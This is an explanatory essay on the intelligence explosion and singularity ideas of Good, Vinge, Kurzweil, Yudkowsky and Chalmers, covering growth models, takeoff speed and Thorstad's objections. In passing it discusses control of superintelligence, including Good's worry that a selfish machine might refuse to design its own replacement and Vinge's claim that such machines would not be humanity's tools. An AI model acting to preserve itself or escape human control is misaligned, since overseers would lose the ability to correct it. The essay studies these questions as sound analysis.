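# Singularitarianism and the intelligence explosion: Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

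## What "singularity" and "singularitarian" mean

Singularitarianism began as the belief that technology will create minds greater than human ones, and a commitment to help bring that about. Writers use "the singularity" for two things that may not coincide: the moment when technology produces greater-than-human intelligence, and a period in which technology changes life so fast that earlier expectations no longer hold.

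The idea has four main authors. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in the 1980s and 1990s. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to general readers with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, built a movement around the idea and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

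Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree about what would cause the singularity, how fast it would happen, when it would come and whether anyone should look forward to it. Outsiders often treat them as one school that predicts a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, partly because of the word "singularity" itself.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function becomes infinite or has no defined value. The usual example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and has no value at x = 0. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density and are no longer useful. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) describes both uses before applying the word to history.

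The mathematical meaning of "singularity" is stricter than most people who borrow the term need. If some measure of technology doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a hundred. This is exponential growth, which has no singularity because the measure never becomes infinite. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), the intervals add up to two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so infinitely many doublings occur within that time. In symbols, growth in proportion to the present level, dy/dt = ky, gives an exponential, while growth in proportion to its square, dy/dt = ky², gives y = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity at time T.

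Kurzweil does not predict anything of the second kind. He writes that growth rates will stay finite, but that the change will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their own minds. His singularity is therefore a metaphor for a very steep curve. People often confuse the two cases. Brad Templeton, who published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, complained in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* that scientists already had a more specific use for the term, but then wrongly described 1/x as rising exponentially towards infinity.

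The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary of John von Neumann. Von Neumann, a mathematician who founded much of game theory and did early work on computing, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading up to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

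People have based a great deal on that sentence, but it is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann. Ulam gave no date or mechanism and did not suggest that thinking machines were involved. Kurzweil nonetheless introduces the line as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying", and reads it as a claim that progress is exponential, though Ulam had written only that it was accelerating. A page later, Ulam likens von Neumann's way of forecasting from history to "analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. No such extension can reach an essential singularity. Ulam may not have had the link in mind, but it suggests that two mathematicians would have taken the phrase to mean a point where extrapolating from the past stops working.

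Vinge used "singularity" to mean the arrival of a new kind of mind, where it had earlier referred to the pace of progress. In a 1983 piece for *Omni*, which the historical SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry reproduces, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In a 2001 interview in the same entry, he compared his view with von Neumann's. Both expected a future that nobody could know in advance, but von Neumann, as Vinge read him, expected it because technology would have advanced so far, while Vinge expected it because technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

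The two ideas soon merged. In a glossary he compiled for the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, More (2001) defined the singularity as a time when development speeds up so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. He credited this to Vinge. In his definition, artificial intelligence is only one of several causes of the acceleration, along with nanotechnology and neuroscience.

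### Terms for machine intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at practically all of it. Neither term implies anything about how the machine came about or how long the step from one to the other would take. In *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 newspaper explainer, Shivam treats AGI as a milestone that might come before a singularity, not as the singularity itself.

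A machine is supposed to get from AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation is better than the last at making the next. A program that tunes its own settings once has improved itself, but the process stops there unless the change makes it better at finding further changes. In a glossary posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) used the name "seed AI" for a machine designed to improve itself recursively. Its builders would only have to get it to some limited level, short of superintelligence, from which it could go on rewriting its own source code without them.

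Recursive self-improvement seems less clear-cut than Shivam suggests in calling it a threshold that one can in principle check, with a system either doing it or not. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of the process, which, as Shivam's article reports, he distinguished from an AI updating its own code with no human involved. Many arrangements lie between a programmer using an AI model to write part of the next model and a machine doing everything unaided, and people will disagree about which of them count as recursive self-improvement.

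"Takeoff" is the rise from about human level to superintelligence. A hard takeoff, nicknamed "FOOM", takes days to months. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, which gives the rest of the world time to react. Usage has changed slightly since 2001, when Yudkowsky's entry for "hard takeoff" covered only hours or weeks and classed months as slow. He thought a hard takeoff was most likely with AI because an AI could quickly absorb enormous amounts of computing power, it could rewrite its own source code, and its basic elements would switch at around two billion cycles a second, against about 200 for a neuron. That ratio of ten million to one compares only components, and how fast a mind made from them would think also depends on how many steps a thought takes.

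Takeoff speed is also a separate question from when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect AGI next year followed by slow progress, or AGI in 2150 followed by superintelligence a week later.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) was annoyed by how many meanings "singularity" had acquired, and he sorted them into three schools of thought in a short post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

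*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so accelerates, and that people are wrong to expect only as much change in the future as they have seen in their own past. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

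Vinge's school is the *event horizon*, named after the boundary of a black hole, from inside which no light escapes. Humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and human brains produced all our progress. The school's core claim is that once technology improves on the brain, whether through AI or by wiring brains to computers, the future will differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is completely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, will move next, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, and on this view the same goes for anything a superhuman mind might do.

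Yudkowsky names Good and himself as advocates of the *intelligence explosion*. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop in which cleverer minds build better tools for making minds cleverer. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that intelligence rapidly rises to superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

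The process sustains itself only if each improvement leads to more than one other on average. If each leads to 0.9 others, a first improvement yields ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and the number keeps rising. The process could still be slow, since fifty rounds of a decade each would take five centuries. The strong claim therefore has a second part, that the work moves from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors, and a critic can dispute either part.

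Yudkowsky's main point is that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast of what the world will be like in 2099, made by extending Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Under the strong event-horizon view, this forecast is impossible because the forecaster would have to predict what minds far smarter than his own will do. The strong intelligence-explosion view implies that the forecast will be wrong, because the curve reflects how fast human engineers worked, and humans will no longer be doing the engineering.

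Kurzweil made such a forecast when he wrote that by the end of this century the nonbiological part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. The other two schools are also hard to reconcile. If the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody has grounds to predict that intelligence will then rise rapidly.

The division is useful, but the man who drew it listed himself as an advocate of one of the three schools, and his institute's work rested on the intelligence explosion. The division fits his rivals less well than it fits him. Kurzweil's chapter has many smooth curves, but he also describes the feedback loop of the intelligence explosion when he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, who invent the technology for becoming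 more intelligent still. In the 2001 interview, Vinge named the creation of something smarter than human as the fundamental reason for the singularity, with unknowability as its result. The schools are best read as three arguments that one author may combine, consistently or not.

### Three definitions of "singularitarian"

The meaning of "singularitarian" has also changed. Mark Plus, a writer in Extropian circles, coined the word in 1991. Yudkowsky's glossary gives its original meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Someone could meet this definition while doing nothing about the Singularity, or while dreading it.

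Yudkowsky wanted the word to have a stricter meaning. In a later remark preserved by the Alignment Forum, he says that Plus had not done much with it, and that he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable "and who works to that end". Thinking the event possible or probable was no longer enough. Yudkowsky explained that the ending "-arian" now meant "advocate of" rather than "believer in".

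Five years later Kurzweil loosened the word again, defining a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This definition requires more than belief but much less than activism, and it reached far more readers than Yudkowsky's. The word "understands" also implies that the singularity is really going to happen. The *Singularitarianism* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, records a still broader use, for anyone who predicts a singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the activist sense call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

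### Expecting it, expecting it suddenly, and wanting it

The three definitions differ because people can believe a singularity is likely without welcoming it, and can welcome the prospect without believing it is likely. How sudden it would be is a separate question, which even the activist definition leaves open. Yudkowsky explicitly included people who used "singularity" to mean only a drastic change brought about by faster technological progress, with no superhuman mind involved.

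Altman is a current example of someone who believes in a singularity and welcomes it but does not expect it to be sudden. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported his announcement on a podcast in July 2026 that humanity was already in the singularity. He expects it to be "hugely positive", according to Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026), and to come about gradually as AI takes over more research and coding. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reported that in the same appearance he put AI on an exponential curve and said that no single moment stood out as the tipping point. In the terms of 2007 this is accelerating change, which a person can accept while rejecting a hard takeoff. By Vinge's definition, it would not be a singularity until something smarter than humans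 existed.

Other combinations are just as coherent. Someone may think that machines will never reach human level, but that if one did, the rest would follow within weeks. Someone else may think a runaway process is likely enough that ways to slow it should be prepared in advance. Shivam reports that in the same fortnight as Altman's remark, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked governments to prepare tools for slowing frontier AI development in case they are ever needed. A person can sign such a request without having decided how likely a singularity is, and many of the signatories build these systems for a living.

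## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than the paper by Good that made it famous. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early thinking about dangerous AI, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machines started to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". In 1959 Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one. He gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963. By his own account, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he finished a first draft of the paper in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964.

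Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for the argument itself. (The volume has a 1965 copyright, and most people use that date.) Most of the paper's fifty or so pages are about other things, such as how groups of neurons might store meanings. The argument goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
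2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

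Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and SuperintelligenceRecord's *good-1965*, the source of this wording, lists the forecast as a failed prediction. But Good gave it only slightly better than even odds, so the miss is weak evidence against his judgment, and none of the five steps in his argument depends on the date.

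The proviso in the last step matters more, because it assumes a large part of what anyone worried about control would want to secure. Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine soon, claiming at the start of the paper that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he expected to learn how to control it from the machine itself. That works only if the machine is already willing to give honest instructions for its own control.

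Good (1962) had already noted that such a machine, if selfish, might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. His solution was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into the form that philosophers now usually discuss. David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, quotes Good's passage at length but stops just before the proviso about docility, as many people do. He then distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that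 person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this explosion is much slower than people usually imagine.

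Chalmers defends the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He counts anything that behaves as intelligently as a person as being that intelligent, which lets him set aside whether the simulation would be conscious. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have some, ought to be able to do it faster.

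The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of creating intelligence that people can easily improve to create greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the process to have cleverer children. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Learning algorithms are more promising. If one produced a human-level machine, its designers could probably improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers thinks that even a simulated brain would help people find an extendible method.

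The third premise is Good's core argument, but Good left out an assumption that Chalmers supplies. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a better machine than any that people could design, and since people designed it, it can design one better than itself. This shows that the second machine can be better than the first, but not how much better, or whether later improvements will be as large. Chalmers therefore adds a *proportionality thesis* that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

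If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, every machine is still more intelligent than its maker and the sequence never ends, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's third step is true in both cases, but only the first produces an explosion.

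Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for one class of machines, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also has a version of the argument for people who doubt that "intelligence" is a single thing, which can be applied to a specific ability such as programming. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and a better programmer can always write a program that is proportionately better still, then programming ability explodes. Whether other abilities, such as doing science or making peace, would rise with it is a separate question.

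Chalmers sorts the ways an intelligence explosion could fail into three kinds. Structural obstacles are that humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, that they may be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns. Correlation obstacles arise if some ability explodes but the abilities people care about don't increase with it. Defeaters include disasters, shortages of energy or money, and a decision by people or machines not to continue. Good's selfish machine is an example of a defeater.

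David Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of will or active prevention. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, since a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he deals with them quickly. His main evidence is that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human, which he considers relatively small, led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. That is thin evidence for the proportionality thesis, the assumption that most of the argument depends on. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on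 this thesis.

### Where the suddenness comes from

The popular idea that an intelligence explosion would happen within a few years or less comes largely from a calculation that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems took over designing faster computers and their first doubling took two years, they would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that these shrinking intervals add up to only four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4), at which point computing speed would be infinite.

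The twentieth doubling would take two minutes. In that time the machines would have to design a new chip, build a factory to make it and move themselves onto it. If a new generation of chips takes at least three months to produce, however fast its designers think, the doublings stop getting quicker after the fourth, and speed then grows sixteenfold every year. Speed no longer reaches infinity, but it still grows much faster than under Moore's law.

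*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computational resources increase rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, and considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound. A mind that ran a million times faster would do about two years of thinking in a minute. That would be extremely useful, but the mind might still get stuck on the same problems. Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent and thinks they work best together. If every doubling of speed came with a 10% gain in intelligence, both would go to infinity at the end of Solomonoff's four years.

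A simple growth equation shows how much the outcome depends on the returns. Suppose intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = 0.1·*I*^*p*, with time in years. The initial growth rate is 10% a year whatever *p* is. If *p* is 1, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, which is roughly the proportionality thesis with generations of a fixed length. It improves less than twice as fast if *p* is below 1, and more than twice as fast if *p* is above 1.

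| Years | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

(The three solutions are (1 + 0.05*t*)², e^(0.1*t*) and 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)².)

After five years, someone with a rough measure of intelligence could hardly tell the three columns apart. After twenty, one system is four times as intelligent as it was at the start, another is about seven times as intelligent, and the third has grown past any limit, with nearly all of its rise in the final year. The suddenness therefore comes from *p*, and Good gave no argument that *p* is above 1 or has any other particular value. Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor depends on a similar threshold. But being above the threshold isn't enough to make the rise sudden. With *p* = 1.1, the curve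 takes a hundred years to reach infinity, and after twenty years *I* is only about 9.3.

No real quantity of this kind follows such a curve all the way to infinity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that AI could follow it even approximately for very long. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice each round of improvement takes time, and the next round can't build on it until it is finished. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. However much each round adds, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit and intelligence never becomes infinite.

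Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but improving how a large model is trained takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. He finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start out exponential, at a pace that human researchers set. It would then become faster than exponential as AI did more of the work and the generations got shorter. Once they couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much steeper exponential and eventually level off.

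Nobody knows where an intelligence explosion would level off. Physics sets some limit, but the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might come first. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the AI that started it. Chalmers argues that human thinking is probably nowhere near the physical limits, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper bound. That seems right, but AI might still never reach those limits.

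### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University gives the most thorough philosophical case against the growth in machine intelligence that Good's argument needs. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may meaningfully approach human levels of it. But he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth that would take them orders of magnitude further. He thinks this matters a great deal because the best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity assumes that one system would pull ahead too quickly for anybody to respond.

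His first reason for doubt is that the claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. Intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In one model from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes less than eighteen months. Past fast growth is weak evidence for this, because fast growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of the *p* > 1 type to world population. The curve reached infinity in 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

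The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

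Thorstad's most relevant figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept pace with Moore's law only by putting in far more labour and money. Thorstad doesn't think replacing the human researchers with AI would solve this, since the easy discoveries run out whoever is making them.

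Another objection is that bottlenecks could limit the speed of improvement. If steps that take up a tenth of a process's time can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, even if the other steps become instantaneous. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate power. Thorstad accepts that some of this work could speed up, but not that all of it could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

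His fourth reason, which overlaps with the third, is physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, circuits overheat if too much energy goes through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than those in 1972, and Thorstad asks in what sense of "intelligent" that could be true.

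He then turns to the positive arguments. Chalmers's comparison between Turing and the average human describes a single moment, very early in the history of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that the machines Turing designed could themselves design anything. This objection is convincing, because a single case from the 1930s and 1940s is very weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines.

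Bostrom calculates the rate at which intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, *p* is 1. Bostrom gets a *p* of 2 by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He bases this assumption on Moore's law and advances in software, which he takes to have together doubled the capacity of computers about every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant, since doubling the capacity of a chip took eighteen times as much research at the end of the period as at the beginning.

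### How well the objections hold up

Bloom's figure refutes the assumption of constant effort, but it slows the predicted explosion only slightly. Chips went through about 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so if the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. In Solomonoff's sum, the AI designers work twice as fast after each doubling, but the next doubling now needs 14% more work. Each interval is therefore about 57% as long as the previous one, instead of 50%, and the total comes to about 4.7 years instead of 4. In the growth equation, if effort rises in proportion to capacity, *p* falls from Bostrom's 2 to about 1.8.

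These calculations are as unrealistic as Solomonoff's, because they leave out factories, money and the size of atoms. But they show that an explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

Ord gives a general version of this, based on a standard economic model of research. With a fixed number of researchers, *p* = 1 − β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so *p* is always below 1. If AI systems do the research, and making them more efficient increases their number, then *p* = 1 + λ − β, where λ is at most 1 and accounts for the duplication and poor coordination that come with more researchers. In that case, *p* is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Economists have tried to estimate these returns for AI software, with uncertain results.

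Strictly, this model describes an explosion in the amount of research that AI systems can do on a given set of computers, which is why Ord calls it a "labour explosion". An enormous number of human-level researchers is not Good's ultraintelligent machine, although they might well build one.

Thorstad also concludes from Bloom's figure that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising. This is true of the effort per doubling, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort per unit. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so the effort per transistor fell. To show that recalcitrance rises, Thorstad needs his fifth reason, that intelligence improves much more slowly than hardware.

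That reason depends on how you measure intelligence. Ord points out that the Elo rating, the usual measure of skill at chess and Go, is a logarithmic scale. With the usual constants, every 400 points gained multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year is improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, and it's hard to see why either scale should be the true measure of intelligence.

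This is equally a problem for Chalmers, who concedes that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. The relevant measure would be how much better each generation of machines is at designing the next, and Elo ratings and transistor counts don't measure this.

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that digital researchers would have large advantages over human ones. They pointed out that a digital mind could run on more hardware than fits inside a skull, and that its signals could travel far faster than those between neurons. It could also copy itself, edit its own workings, and share its goals with its copies more reliably than human colleagues do. Thorstad allows for such advantages in a footnote, but writes that they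 affect how much research gets done, whereas his point is about how much each unit of research achieves. The distinction is fair, but the growth rate depends on both quantities.

The value of the copies is harder to estimate. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, and a co-author have written a paper replying to recent sceptics. Under *Rebooting the singularity*, the post announcing the paper, a commenter objected that AI systems running in parallel are identical clones, whereas human researchers each bring different ideas and training. The co-author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring humans has to hire less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted this for a couple of copies, but thought a large company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots throughout.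 In Ord's terms, they were arguing about λ. Neither had data on what happens when you copy a good researcher a thousand times, and it seems quite possible that the first ten copies would be far more useful than the last ten.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks withstands these objections better than the rest of his case. More and faster researchers don't make concrete set any sooner, and some experiments can't be sped up either. If a tenth of the time spent on AI research can't be shortened, automating the rest will make the research at most ten times as fast.

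Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would give the world a decade of progress at the human pace every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change. Davidson and his co-author similarly separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad's objections work well against a thousandfold rise in eighteen months. To rule out a tenfold speed-up on the same grounds, he would have to show that well over a tenth of the work cannot be hurried. If half of it could not be, for instance, AI could at most double the pace.

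## Vernor Vinge's prediction of the end of the human era

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper given at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He accepted Good's argument but thought Good had ignored its most disturbing consequences. A machine of the kind Good described, he wrote, would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

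### From fiction to forecast

Vinge came to the idea through a problem in writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (*Analog*, 1966) is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence. The natural sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge once tried to write something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (The recollection appears in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a site that explains ideas about AI.) An author can invent a character who is stronger or richer than he is, but a much cleverer character would have ideas the author can't think of.

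Vinge extended this problem to history as a whole in a January 1983 piece for *Omni*. He later called it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. By 1993 he was reporting that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now the wall seemed close. Vinge still needed a separate argument that superhuman minds were coming, because novelists' inability to imagine such minds is not evidence that they are.

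### Four routes and a date

The 1993 paper lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

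Vinge took the existence of four routes as a reason for confidence, and in a later talk still called it one of the strongest arguments for the singularity (Vinge, 2010). Its strength depends on whether the routes could fail separately. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%, but if they all depended on the same thing, it might be little more than 30%. In the 1993 paper, the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge added in a reprint that the fourth does too, indirectly.

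Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Nobody knew how much hardware a human-level mind would need. At a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, some participants thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, which is close to the range Vinge predicted. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the brain might be ten billion times as powerful as the computers of the time.

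If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows a thousandfold in about 15 years and ten-billionfold in about 50. Even on the most pessimistic guess, the event is delayed only until the early 2040s, as long as the doubling continues. Vinge also expected the software to take a lot of trial and error, so machines would probably need far more raw computing power than the brain before any became self-aware.

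### Why he expected it to be sudden

Vinge's main argument that the change would be rapid is a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because the only way to test a new design is to produce the animal and see whether it survives. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far ahead of us, he thought, as we are ahead of other animals. They could also create still more intelligent machines in even less time.

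Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise even the researchers who set it off, who might have been "just tweaking some parameters". In a September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change, he suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He called this "a Very Bad Thing" and compared it to the onset of an avalanche or an earthquake. He was much more hopeful about a soft takeoff, and thought people might not agree on when it began or ended.

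Vinge (2008), in *Signs of the singularity* in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, gave two reasons for taking a hard takeoff seriously. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

Neither reason supports a transition that takes only hours. Slammer didn't have to invent anything, since it copied a finished program onto machines that were already running. The rise of humans shows that a new kind of mind can greatly increase the pace of change, but it took a very long time, and we can't infer from it how large the next increase would be. By 2010 Vinge preferred a comparison with the Cambrian explosion, when many complex forms of life appeared about half a billion years ago. He thought as much variety might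 appear within decades in the coming era, which fits a slower transition better than one of 100 hours.

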